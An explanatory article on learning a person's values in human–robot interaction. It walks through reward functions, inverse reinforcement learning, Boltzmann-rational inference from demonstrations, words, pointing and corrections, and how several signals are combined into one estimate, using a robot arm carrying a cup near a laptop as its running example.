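# Combining speech, gesture and display for value alignment between humans and robots

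## Value alignment between a person and a robot, and the channels that carry it

In robotics, value alignment is the match between the objective a robot pursues and the one its human partner wants it to pursue. The match has to cover the relative weight of competing goals as well as the goals themselves, because a robot that knows everything a person wants can still make trade-offs that person would not accept. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

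For example, a robot arm might be putting a cup away on a shelf near an open laptop. The user wants the cup on the upper shelf, wants it put there quickly, and wants it kept well clear of the laptop because it may still have coffee in it. These wishes conflict because the quickest path to the upper shelf runs close to the keyboard. To choose a path, the robot needs something like a number for how many seconds of delay the user would accept for another ten centimetres of clearance, but most people have never worked one out.

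### Why one demonstration is not enough

A reward function supplies that number. It is a rule that scores robot behaviour by how well it serves the person's goals, and the robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a common form of it, R(τ) = θᵀφ(τ). Here τ is a trajectory, meaning the whole path the arm takes, φ(τ) is a list of measured features of that path, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. For the cup, a crude version would be:

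R = a × (1 if the cup ends on the upper shelf, otherwise 0) + b × (closest distance to the laptop, in centimetres) − c × (time taken, in seconds)

The weights a, b and c represent the user's values. The features are things that might matter, and somebody or something has to list them. A consideration missing from the list gets no weight, however much the user cares about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a language model for part of this job. The prompt describes an arm carrying a fragile coffee cup and names eight candidate features, from the tilt of the cup to its distance from a fork. The model has to judge whether ignoring each feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome.

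Users rarely know their own weights, so the usual way to find them is through demonstrations, in which the user performs the task. For example, the user might guide the robot's arm to the shelf with a cup in its gripper. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares this with copying the person's actions directly, and favours learning the reward where the robot has to generalise. It also notes that the problem is ill-posed, since several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

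One demonstration can give the robot only a lower bound on how much the user values clearance. Suppose the arm has two routes to the upper shelf. The direct one takes 4 seconds and passes 10 centimetres from the laptop; the detour takes 7 seconds and stays 40 centimetres away. The user guides the arm along the detour. If the choice was deliberate, the user accepted 3 more seconds for 30 more centimetres, and so will accept a delay of at least a tenth of a second per centimetre. A user who would accept a fifth of a second per centimetre makes this choice, and so does one who would accept a full minute. The next day a stack of books blocks the way, and the detour takes 20 seconds longer than the direct route for the same 30 centimetres. The first user now wants the direct route and the second still wants the detour, but the robot cannot tell from the demonstration which user it has.

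That example assumes the robot already knows which features the user had in mind, but it usually doesn't. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes a demonstration in which a robot arm curves around a laptop with a person nearby. The robot could conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or just move in curves. Even with only five features and three settings for each (seek, avoid or ignore), the paper's simulated experiments have 242 distinct preferences.

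More demonstrations help only if the person attends to everything that matters. Merker and colleagues consider a user who, while showing a robot how to carry coffee, concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets its distance from a laptop vary between attempts. The user may not care about the laptop, or may have found it too hard to track tilt, collisions and distance all at once. In their model, the weight of each feature is multiplied by a second number, which represents how consistently the person attended to that feature. When the second number is close to zero, every possible weight fits the data equally well, and a robot that interprets the variation as indifference will later carry coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop.

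A sensible robot therefore keeps a belief, which assigns probabilities to the person's possible goals or reward functions, instead of committing to one. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the standard method, which starts from prior probabilities, computes how likely the observed behaviour would be under each candidate reward, and reweights the candidates accordingly. After the guided detour, the robot might put 50 percent on "avoid the laptop", 30 percent on "stay near the user" and 20 percent on "move in curves". Averaging the candidates isn't safe because, according to the survey, the result can be a reward function whose best behaviour contradicts what the person did.

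### Adding channels

Demonstration is only one way for a person to convey a preference. The user of the arm could also speak, point, look at the shelf, push the gripper aside or tap a screen. Each of these channels of communication is called a modality. The robot can also communicate with the person through modalities such as its motion, its voice, a display or a vibration in a handle.

A second channel can resolve ambiguity that more input through the first would not. If the user says only "Stay away", the robot can't tell whether the words refer to the laptop, the table or the person. The demonstration was also ambiguous, but in a different way. Only "stay away from the laptop" fits both the curved path and the sentence. Hwang and colleagues build their method on this overlap, using the path to show the robot how to act and the sentence to narrow down which parts of the scene matter.

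The idea of pairing speech with gesture goes back to work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bolt (1980), in *Put-That-There*, described a user in a chair facing a wall-sized screen, with a position sensor on one wrist and a speech recogniser that held at most 120 words. The user could point at a coloured shape, say "Put that", point somewhere else and say "there". The system read the pointing coordinates at the moment it recognised the pronoun. It also gave visual feedback: a small white cursor followed the pointing hand, and a shape lost some of its colour once the system had selected it. Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, in *Put-that-there*, assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate and had the system ask aloud about unclear input. OpenAI opened its September 2026 launch video for GPT-6 Astra with the original footage of the demonstration, as the MIT Media Lab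 recounted in *In 1979, Researchers Here Said "Put That There"* (2026).

Designers of such interfaces have a compact vocabulary for how modalities relate to each other, known by the initials CARE. Serrano and Nigay (2009), in *Temporal Aspects of CARE-based Multimodal Fusion*, restate the four relations, which carry over easily to the arm and the cup:

| Relation | Rule | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|
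| Complementarity | The person needs all the modalities together; none is enough alone | Saying "Put it there" while pointing at the upper shelf |
| Assignment | Only one modality can do the job | Only a red button stops the arm |
| Redundancy | Two modalities carry the same meaning within the same short period | Saying "upper shelf" while pointing at the upper shelf |
| Equivalence | Any one of the modalities is enough, and the person chooses | Either saying "upper shelf" or tapping it on a tablet |

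The relation depends on the scene as much as on the devices. Bolt noticed that if the screen held only one triangle, the word "blue" in "the blue triangle" added nothing. Similarly, pointing while saying "the cup" is complementary if the table holds six cups and redundant if it holds one. *Multimodal Continuation-style Architectures for Human-Robot Interaction* (Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky, 2019) gives two dialogues with an animated agent. In one, the person says "Put it in front of you"; in the other, the person says "Put it there" and points. The two versions are equivalent when words can describe the spot, but only the one with the gesture works when the spot is too awkward to describe.

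Complementarity and redundancy both require fusion, the combination of signals from several modalities into one estimate. Serrano and Nigay built a software component for each. The complementarity component joins two signals that arrive within a set time window. The redundancy component passes on one signal and drops the other, on the grounds that the duplicate adds no information. This is reasonable for turning a slide, one of their applications, but less suitable for a robot with a belief to update, because two noisy signals that agree are usually better evidence than either alone.

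### Objects, end states and weights

The command "Put that there" specifies an object and a destination, but not how fast to move or what to keep away from. This gap matters when reading research on multimodal robots, because a signal can help a robot work out three separate things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

One thing the robot may not know is which object the person means. A request such as "Bring me that cup", an example from *Take That for Me* (2025), doesn't specify which cup, but a glance or a pointing finger can. Much multimodal research aims to identify the object in this way. *SemanticScanpath* (2025) defines its problem as finding the object or objects a request involves, given an utterance, a record of the user's gaze and a set of objects. *LEGS-POMDP* (2026) combines language with a cone drawn around the pointing direction to search for an object.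 (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for choosing actions when the robot can only infer the true state of things.) Neither problem includes a trade-off between speed and clearance.

A robot may also need to learn what end state the person wants, such as the cup on the upper shelf, whatever path it takes to get there. In *HINT-Blimp* (2026), for example, participants had to send a robotic blimp to one of eight locations, which the robot did not know in advance, by pushing it, giving spoken directions, or mixing the two. Nearly half of the successes with pushing alone needed only one push. Voice alone failed in 37 of 100 trials, and participants found targets with close neighbours the hardest to communicate. These findings about channels are useful, but the robot only had to work out which of the eight locations the person wanted. Reaching the right one did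 not teach it whether the person would have preferred a slower, safer flight.

Only the remaining part, how the person weighs competing goals, is value in the strict sense. In the cup example, it is the ratio between b and c, which is how many seconds a centimetre is worth to the person. Merker and colleagues try to recover such weights, as do Hwang and colleagues.

It is hard to say exactly how the field divides its effort among the three. *Gaze and Speech in Multimodal Human-Computer Interaction* (Khan, Weidner and colleagues, 2026) reviews 103 studies from 1991 to 2025 and finds that systems recurrently combine gaze and speech to resolve ambiguity, to tie references to things in the scene, and to adapt to the user's state. The first two uses are close to the question of which object a person means. But the review covers computers in general and sorts studies by interaction style, method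 of combination, task and domain, so it does not count how many tried to learn a trade-off.

The imbalance may exist partly because people seldom state their trade-offs. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran design workshops with 20 participants and then had 12 people work with a shape-changing robotic wall that a hidden operator controlled. Participants wanted to feel in charge of the wall but also expected it to pick up on context they had never stated. People can easily point at an object, but they have no obvious gesture for a trade-off such as "I'd wait five seconds longer, but not twenty".

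### Two directions, three quantities

So far the information has flowed from the person to the robot. The person also has to know what the robot has understood, or there is no way of telling whether to correct it, trust it or take the cup out of its gripper. Yuan and colleagues describe both directions with three quantities, which they devised for a cooperative computer game, the Scout Exploration Game. Each is a set of percentages that divides 100 points of importance among the goals, so that raising one goal means lowering another:

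- the user's true values;
- the robot's estimate of the user's values;
- the user's estimate of the robot's current values.

Two-way alignment, which Yuan and colleagues call bidirectional, requires the robot's estimate of the user's values to move closer to the user's true values, and the user's understanding of the robot to move closer to the robot's current estimate.

Suppose the user of the arm gives 60 points to clearance from the laptop, 30 to the right shelf and 10 to speed. After a few hurried demonstrations, the robot has settled on 20, 30 and 50. The user assumes the lesson went well, believes the robot has learned 60, 30 and 10, and leaves the room without worrying. The robot's weights are far from both the user's own weights and the weights the user thinks it has. In the reverse case, the robot has the right weights, but the user thinks it puts speed first. This user stays close,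 interrupts good movements, and may issue corrections that make the robot's correct estimate worse.

There is also a mixed case, in which the robot's values are wrong but the user estimates them correctly. The user's estimate has to match the robot's current values so that the user can correct them. For example, a user who can see that the robot is giving 50 points to speed knows exactly what to change. Yuan and colleagues complain that most systems built to explain a machine's decisions only help the person understand a fixed model, and that the person's response rarely changes how the model decides.

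Watching the robot work gives the user some information, but leaves the same ambiguity as before, with the roles exchanged. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models a person who starts by considering every possible set of robot weights. After each movement, the person rules out the weights under which some alternative would have scored better, and the smaller the remaining region, the more informative the movement was. If the arm carries the cup past the laptop at 40 centimetres when the direct route would have been 3 seconds faster, the user can infer that the robot values each extra centimetre of distance at a tenth of a second or more. The user can't tell from that one trip whether the robot would still take the detour if it added 20 seconds.

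## What a word, a gesture or a correction reveals about a person's goal

When a user guides the arm round the laptop, the robot learns about their values only because they could have taken another route. If the detour had been the only route to the shelf, any user would have taken it, whatever their values. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to feedback in general, treating a demonstration, a sentence or a press of the off switch as a choice from a set of options. The robot assumes that the person more or less reliably picks the option that best serves their goals, and infers the goals from the choice.

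### A signal as a choice

The robot needs two things before it can learn this way. One is the choice set, the options the person could have chosen from when giving the signal. If the robot shows the user two paths on a screen and asks which is better, it knows exactly what the options were. Usually, though, the set is implicit and the robot has to assume one, because the user isn't given a list of, for example, all the ways to carry a cup.

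The robot needs a grounding function, a rule that translates a signal into the robot behaviours it stands for. This is because a reward function can score only paths, and signals such as a sentence or a shove are not paths. For a sentence, the grounding function supplies the paths that satisfy it. A guided demonstration needs no translation because it is already a path.

The robot then models the person with a formula known as Boltzmann rationality, which psychologists and economists also use. For a person with reward function r, the probability of choosing option c from the choice set C is:

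P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C

Here ψ is the grounding function, so r(ψ(c)) is the score of the behaviour that c stands for. If a signal stands for several behaviours, the robot uses their average score. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the signal that best fits the goal. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they become almost certain to choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for someone who settles for an option that is good enough on average, and a lower standard gives a lower β.

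Finally, the robot applies Bayes' rule, reweighting its belief in each reward function by the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice.

For the cup, suppose the robot considers only two kinds of user and two paths, and sets β to 1:

| Kind of user | Score of the detour | Score of the direct path | Probability of choosing the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the laptop | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
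| Cares only about speed | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The 0.88 is e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 7.39 ÷ 8.39. If the robot started with even odds and the user takes the detour, its belief that the user cares about the laptop rises to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), which is 0.77. The robot isn't certain because, in this model, a user who cares only about speed still takes the detour about 27% of the time, perhaps through inattention or a clumsy grip.

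The same detour raises the robot's belief to 0.99 when β is 5, but only to 0.54 when β is 0.1. A robot that overestimates how carefully its user behaves will therefore infer too much from an accident.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, pushes and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues fit a long list of signals into this form. Five of them matter most for the arm:

| Signal | Choice set | Behaviour it stands for |
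|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path the person picks |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button, or leave the robot alone | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still. Not pressing: the planned path |
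| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All the paths that fit the instruction, each equally likely |

A signal carries information only about the ways in which the options the person could choose from differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function under which crossing the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same path does show that the goal matters, because the person could have shown a path that ended somewhere else. From a push in the middle of the path, the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal, since every push leaves the end point in place.

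The same reasoning makes the off switch informative. If the user hits the red button as the cup swings towards the keyboard, a simple robot just stops. A robot that treats the press as a choice also infers that the user preferred stopping to its planned path, so it can avoid similar paths in future. It can't tell from the press alone whether the problem was the laptop, the speed or the tilt of the cup.

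People don't have to intend any of this. Jeon and colleagues point out that an untrodden carpet beside a paved path is evidence that people have been avoiding the carpet. (People who do intend it, and choose their actions to teach the robot, need a different model, which a later section covers.)

### What the speaker could have said instead

A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. Jeon and colleagues argue that this would be a mistake, because a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have asked for that. Linguists call this interpretation pragmatic because the listener considers what the speaker chose not to say as well as the literal meaning.

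The formula produces the pragmatic reading by itself. Suppose a robot stands beside a pond, and its user wants it either to walk round to the far side or to stay put. The behaviour the user wants scores 2 and the other scores 0. The user can say only "Do not go into the water", which fits both behaviours, or "Stay there", which fits one. For a user who wants the robot on the far side, the sentence about water has an average score of 1 and "Stay there" scores 0, so this user chooses the sentence about water with probability 0.73. For a user who wants the robot to stay put, the scores are 1 and 2, and the probability falls to 0.27. If the robot starts at even odds and hears the sentence about water, it raises the probability that the user wants it to walk round to 0.73, whereas a literal listener would stay at 0.5.

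But what the robot learns from a sentence depends on which other sentences it thinks the user considered. If "Walk round the pond" is added to the choice set, both kinds of user mention the water with the same probability, 0.24, and the robot is back at even odds.

Jeon and colleagues note that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts framework, a standard model in cognitive science. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, explain the framework with the sentence "I ate some of the cookies". A literal listener takes this to mean any number above zero, including all of them. A speaker who knows this picks the most informative true sentence, so they would say "all" if they had eaten every cookie. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice of "some" and concludes that the speaker didn't eat them all.

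Sumers and colleagues then apply the framework to reward functions. They distinguish an instruction, which names an action, from a description, which gives the value of a feature. For the arm, "Take the long way round" is an instruction and "Spilling coffee on the laptop would be terrible" is close to a description. Their 99 participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms and chose 2,772 messages from menus. Participants favoured instructions, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, when a tourist would visit only the patch in view, but favoured descriptions, such as the value of spots, when the tourist would go on alone to unknown patches.

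A listener can use this pattern, because the type of message is a clue to how far the speaker meant it to apply. A literal listener who learned from participants' messages would earn 0.79 points per choice in future patches. A pragmatic listener who also inferred how far ahead the speaker was looking would earn 0.94. Pragmatic listeners who made a fixed assumption about this would earn only 0.83 and 0.91, so part of the gain depends on having the right model of the speaker. A listener with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75, so one message still leaves a lot unknown.

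The wording of an instruction can reveal a preference. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. Because the customer could have called it the expensive one, the choice of words suggests that the airline matters more than the price. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 such requests from pairs of people playing a booking game, in which one player had hidden weights on eight features of a flight. A model that used the wording to infer both the weights and the intended flight was 12 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used it only to identify the flight. However, Lin and colleagues observe that even players who tried to describe all their preferences left their trade-offs ambiguous.

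Large language models can now do some of this pragmatic inference without an explicit list of alternatives. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on instructions for building with blocks, some of which left out a colour or a number. When the speaker omitted only what the context made clear, GPT 5.1 filled the gap correctly in 98 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89 percent. The models reported lower confidence with another speaker, who was careless enough that the obvious guess was often wrong. But when they could ask a question for a small penalty, they either asked too much regardless of who was speaking or guessed when they should have asked. A household robot that guessed in this way would act on a user's careless instructions even after detecting that they were unreliable.

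### What a pointing finger leaves out

Jeon and colleagues don't include pointing in their list of signals, but they offer their method as a recipe for new ones, so it should work for pointing too. The choice set is every direction in which the user could have pointed. Grounding maps the direction to an object, then maps the object to something the robot can do with it, such as fetching it.

Systems that interpret pointing mostly model how a pointing direction maps to an object. *Point & Grasp* (2026) casts a ray from the user's hand and finds where it meets the surface the objects stand on. It gives each object a likelihood proportional to exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²), where d is the distance from that spot to the object's centre and σ sets how much error to allow. *Take That for Me* instead uses the angle between the line from the user's eye to the wrist and the line from the eye to each object.

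The formula with σ has the same form as the Boltzmann one, with minus the squared distance as the score and 1 ÷ (2σ²) in place of β. If the ray lands 5 centimetres from one cup and 15 from another, and σ is 10 centimetres, a robot with no other information should assign the nearer cup a probability of 0.73.

The weights of the reward function don't appear in this calculation. A user who would wait a fifth of a second for each extra centimetre of clearance points at the cup in the same way as one who would wait a full minute. Because the gesture is equally likely under either set of weights, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief about them unchanged, even if a better camera makes it more certain that the user means the cup.

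This conclusion holds when the user is picking out an object, but people also point for other reasons. Jiang, Stacy and colleagues (2021), in *Individual vs. Joint Perception*, start from Wittgenstein's puzzle about pointing to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour. The gesture is much the same each time, so the viewer has to work out from context which is meant. They imagine an experienced hunter who points at a broken stick that a novice has already seen and ignored. The novice gets no new sensory information, but realises that the stick is a trace of their prey.

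In their model, the choice set has only two options, to point or not to point. They tested it in a simulated game where a hunter must find a monster from unreliable smells, and a guide who knows the monster's position can only draw attention to a smell the hunter has already noticed. Hunters that interpreted the gesture as an attempt to help scored higher than hunters that ignored it. They also scored higher than hunters that counted the smell twice, so the benefit came from working out why the guide had pointed. The benefit disappeared when the penalty for moving was so low that hunters explored anyway, or so high that they shot at once.

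Similarly, if the user points at the laptop as the arm moves the cup toward it, the user probably isn't asking for the laptop. The user could have let the arm continue, and someone who cares about the laptop is more likely to point, so the robot should become more confident that the laptop matters. The robot learns very little about how much it matters, because the gesture looks the same whether the user cares intensely or mildly, though a user who cares intensely may be somewhat more likely to point.

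Pointing at a place can reveal a little more. Suppose the user points to a spot on the upper shelf that takes two seconds longer to reach than a nearer one but is farther from the laptop. If the nearer spot was free, the choice gives the robot the same kind of lower bound as a guided detour. The information comes from the choice between two end states, so saying "the left end of the shelf" would have conveyed it just as well.

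### Using words to interpret a demonstration

Language can name a feature directly. Hwang and colleagues use this in Masked IRL (inverse reinforcement learning). Their method still applies the usual exponential formula to the demonstration, but uses the sentence to limit which features the reward function can depend on.

The robot in the experiments describes each moment with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A language model (GPT-4o) receives the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalises the reward function whenever its score changes, so the function gradually learns to ignore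 them.

A penalty reduces the reward function's dependence on numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh an incorrect mask. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting those numbers to zero. This worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, because one mistake permanently removes information.

For a vague instruction such as "Stay away", a second language model (GPT-5) compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes full sentences that would explain the difference. The correct sentence was among its proposals 76.4 percent of the time. This raised the masks' F1 score from 0.670 to 0.783, compared with 0.882 for instructions that were clear from the start. The F1 score is lower when a mask marks irrelevant numbers or misses relevant ones.

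In simulation, a standard method that feeds the sentence to the reward function without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well as the method with masks. Hwang and colleagues also trained on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot arm, and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's chosen path was than the best one available. Compared with the standard method, regret was 44.8 percent lower with masks from the language model and 59.4 percent lower with perfect masks.

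These are good results for learning which features matter, but they don't cover trade-offs between features. The simulated users could only seek, avoid or ignore each feature, so the robot never had to learn that a user cared three times as much about the laptop as about the table.

### How well people teach by showing and by telling

Hwang and colleagues assume that demonstrations convey how to act and words convey what matters. Experiments with human learners mostly support this assumption, with one important condition.

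Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had 164 pairs of people play a game in which a learner steered a character around a screen to collect coloured shapes. The learner saw shapes and colours but not what they were worth. After each round, a teacher who knew the values either sent written messages or replayed the round as a demonstration. Some teachers could also see the shapes and colours, while others saw only the number of points for each object. The learners' average final scores were:

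| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only points |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without any teacher also averaged 59, so the messages did not help once teacher and learner no longer saw the same features. Teachers who could see the colours wrote general rules about pink and turquoise, while the others had to write things like "top left corner is the best", which was no use in the next round. Demonstrations still helped because a teacher could play well without knowing what the learner saw.

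*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, tested harder rules. Among 208 pairs, both methods worked for a simple rule, such as "blue is good", but words were clearly better for rules that combined several features. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. In another experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the features from the teacher again made teaching by words less effective and left demonstration almost unaffected. At the intermediate level of difficulty, teachers found demonstration easy but their learners found it hard, which suggests that demonstration leaves most of the work to the learner.

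The condition about shared features matters a great deal for robots. A user who says "be careful near the laptop" needs the robot to have a feature that corresponds to the laptop. If it doesn't, the user is like the teacher who saw only points, and should probably take hold of the robot's arm instead. However, all the learners in these experiments were people, who are much better than current reward-learning methods at guessing the rule behind an example.

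Words can also state a trade-off outright, which no single demonstration can do. To show how precise language can be, Sumers and colleagues give the example of a person saying that one pink circle is worth two white ones. But people rarely talk this way, even when they are trying to be helpful, as the flight-booking game showed.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a user drags the arm away from the laptop, the path also gets longer, the arm's posture changes and the cup moves away from the edge of the table. Any of these changes could have been the point of the correction. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose having the user change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the user moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can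 explain the edit. In the terms of reward-rational choice, the user chooses among possible arrangements of the scene, each of which stands for the same motion in different surroundings.

Users make these edits in extended reality, where a virtual arm can sweep over a virtual laptop without breaking anything. They can also swap a full cup for an empty one to express a preference that they couldn't express by pushing the arm.

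The clearest test puts a harmless cup next to the laptop. When trained on corrections to the arm, all the learning methods learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, rather than the laptop specifically. When trained on edits that moved the laptop away, one network learned a pattern close to the correct one. It scores each object by its position relative to the gripper and by properties such as whether it is open or fragile. Two more flexible networks, which can also represent relations between objects, avoided too wide an area. An earlier method, built for corrections to the arm, failed to link the edits to the laptop at all.

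Environment edits can distinguish between explanations that corrections leave ambiguous, but only if the robot represents objects in the right way. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves and have not yet run a study with users, who may find it odd to move a laptop to show a robot what they want. They also suggest that edits could reveal trade-offs. For example, if a user slides the laptop away and stops as soon as the motion is acceptable, the stopping point shows where extra clearance is no longer worth the effort. They leave recovering weights from such edits to future work.

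### When the robot guesses the options wrongly

All of these methods rely on the robot knowing what else the person could have done, and for most signals it has to guess, a risk Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, the detour raised the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.77. If a stack of books had blocked the direct path and the robot hadn't detected it, the belief would still have risen to 0.77. It should have stayed at 0.5, because the detour was the only option and both kinds of user would have taken it.

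*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a better offer. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The error can even lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the user wants. Suppose the user can reach only two paths for the cup, one 5 centimetres from the laptop and one 10 centimetres away, and takes the safer one at 10. The robot assumes that the options were 10, 25 and 40 centimetres, all equally quick. Since the user appears to have passed over two safer paths for the one closest to the laptop, the robot concludes that the user wants the cup near the laptop.

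Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulated grid worlds, using regret relative to a robot that knows the true options. Median regret was zero in each of the five classes of mistake they defined, so the typical error was harmless. The harm was concentrated in the class that includes the example above, where the best option was one the robot only imagined and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. Mean regret in that class was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7. When the robot imagined extra options, including the best one, but knew about all the real ones, mean regret was 0.23.

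They therefore suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few. In the example, adding the path at 5 centimetres would show the robot that the user had avoided something worse. This approach makes the worst mistakes less likely, but it doesn't help with the peanuts, where the robot mistakenly included an option the shopper never noticed. Similarly, an extra alternative eliminated a correct inference in the example of the sentences by the pond.

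For language, the robot may not need a programmer to list the alternatives by hand. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) used language models to propose the alternative sentences or interpretations that a pragmatic model needs. The language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives. They were less reliable at evaluating them by formal or theoretical criteria, and did better at intuitive judgements. No comparable source of alternatives exists for pushes and guided paths, where the real options depend on how far the user can reach and what the user notices.

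## Combining several signals into one estimate of the goal

A user who says "the red one" while pointing vaguely to the right has given the robot two clues, and the robot needs a way to combine them. The standard method is multiplication. For each goal the user might have, the robot works out how probable each signal would be if that were the goal, then multiplies the probabilities together. Jeon and colleagues state the rule for reward functions:

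P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each term on the right comes from the Boltzmann formula for a single signal, with that signal's own choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient. Bayes' rule then turns the product into a belief, as it does for one signal. The signals can differ in type and arrive at different times. A demonstration on Monday, a push on Wednesday and a press of the off switch on Friday can all update the same belief about how much the user cares about the laptop.

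The rule assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. If an observer already knew exactly what the user wanted, hearing the words would not help them predict the gesture. The signals will usually agree because the same goal produced both, but the rule assumes that they have no other reason to agree.

### Three cups

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the goal is just an object. Suppose there are three cups on the table, and the robot starts with equal odds on each:

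| | Red cup, left | Red cup, right | Blue cup, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of "the red one" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of a vague point to the right | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.225 | 0.040 |
| Belief (product ÷ 0.31) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The words fit both red cups equally well, and the gesture fits the two cups on the right almost equally well. Only the red cup on the right fits both signals. Together, the signals raise the probability the robot assigns to that cup to 0.73, but neither alone would have raised the probability of any cup above 0.5.

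Suppose the robot also tracks the user's gaze, which is directed to the right too, with the same likelihoods as the gesture. Multiplying by the gesture's row a second time raises the belief in the right-hand red cup to 0.85, which would be correct if the gaze were separate evidence. But people tend to look where they are pointing. If the user's eyes merely followed the hand, the gaze was predictable from the gesture, so it adds no information about the goal and the belief should stay at 0.73.

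The same mistake can happen with a single channel over time. If a camera takes ten pictures of one motionless hand and the robot counts each as a new gesture, its belief rises to 0.98. This matters in practice because robots often process speech and gesture as they arrive. Whitney, Eldon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time*, built a filter that continuously updates its belief about the intended object. The longer a person points at an object, the higher the probability the filter assigns to it. The filter also allows for a small chance at each step that the person has moved on to another object, which limits how far the belief can climb but doesn't make the repeated pictures independent.

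Later systems make the same independence assumption. *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues) treats speech, gaze and pointing as independent given the item the person wants, with one exception handled by hand. People look at an item when the robot asks about it, whether or not it is the right one, so the robot ignores gaze for one second after each question. *LEGS-POMDP*, which searches for objects using language and a pointing cone, also multiplies its signals together. It lists the assumption as a limitation, because a word such as "this" and the gesture that goes with it are not separate pieces of evidence.

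### How much to trust each signal

The rationality coefficients (β) let the robot treat some signals as more reliable than others. A user may choose words carefully but push the robot's heavy arm clumsily, so the robot should use a higher β for the words. If it used the same β for both, it would give too much weight to the push or too little to the words.

Systems that look for objects usually get the same effect from other numbers. For example, Rosen and colleagues assume typical errors of 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) for gaze and 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) for pointing. The penalty for a miss is inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so a miss of a given angle counts nine times as heavily against an item for gaze as for pointing.

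LEGS-POMDP raises each likelihood to a power, which serves as its weight. A weight of 0 removes the signal, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as counting it twice, so lower weights can correct for double counting. If the robot gives gaze and pointing a weight of one half each, its belief in the right-hand red cup falls back to 0.73. However, fixed weights would be wrong whenever the user's eyes and hand provided separate evidence.

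Pointing probably deserves less weight than it seems to. The LEGS-POMDP evaluation used 4,221 examples of people referring to objects to compare several ways of calculating pointing direction from a person's body. The best one averaged the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist, and was still off by 14.4 degrees on average. At two metres, that is an error of about half a metre, which could easily cover all three cups.

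### When speech and gesture disagree

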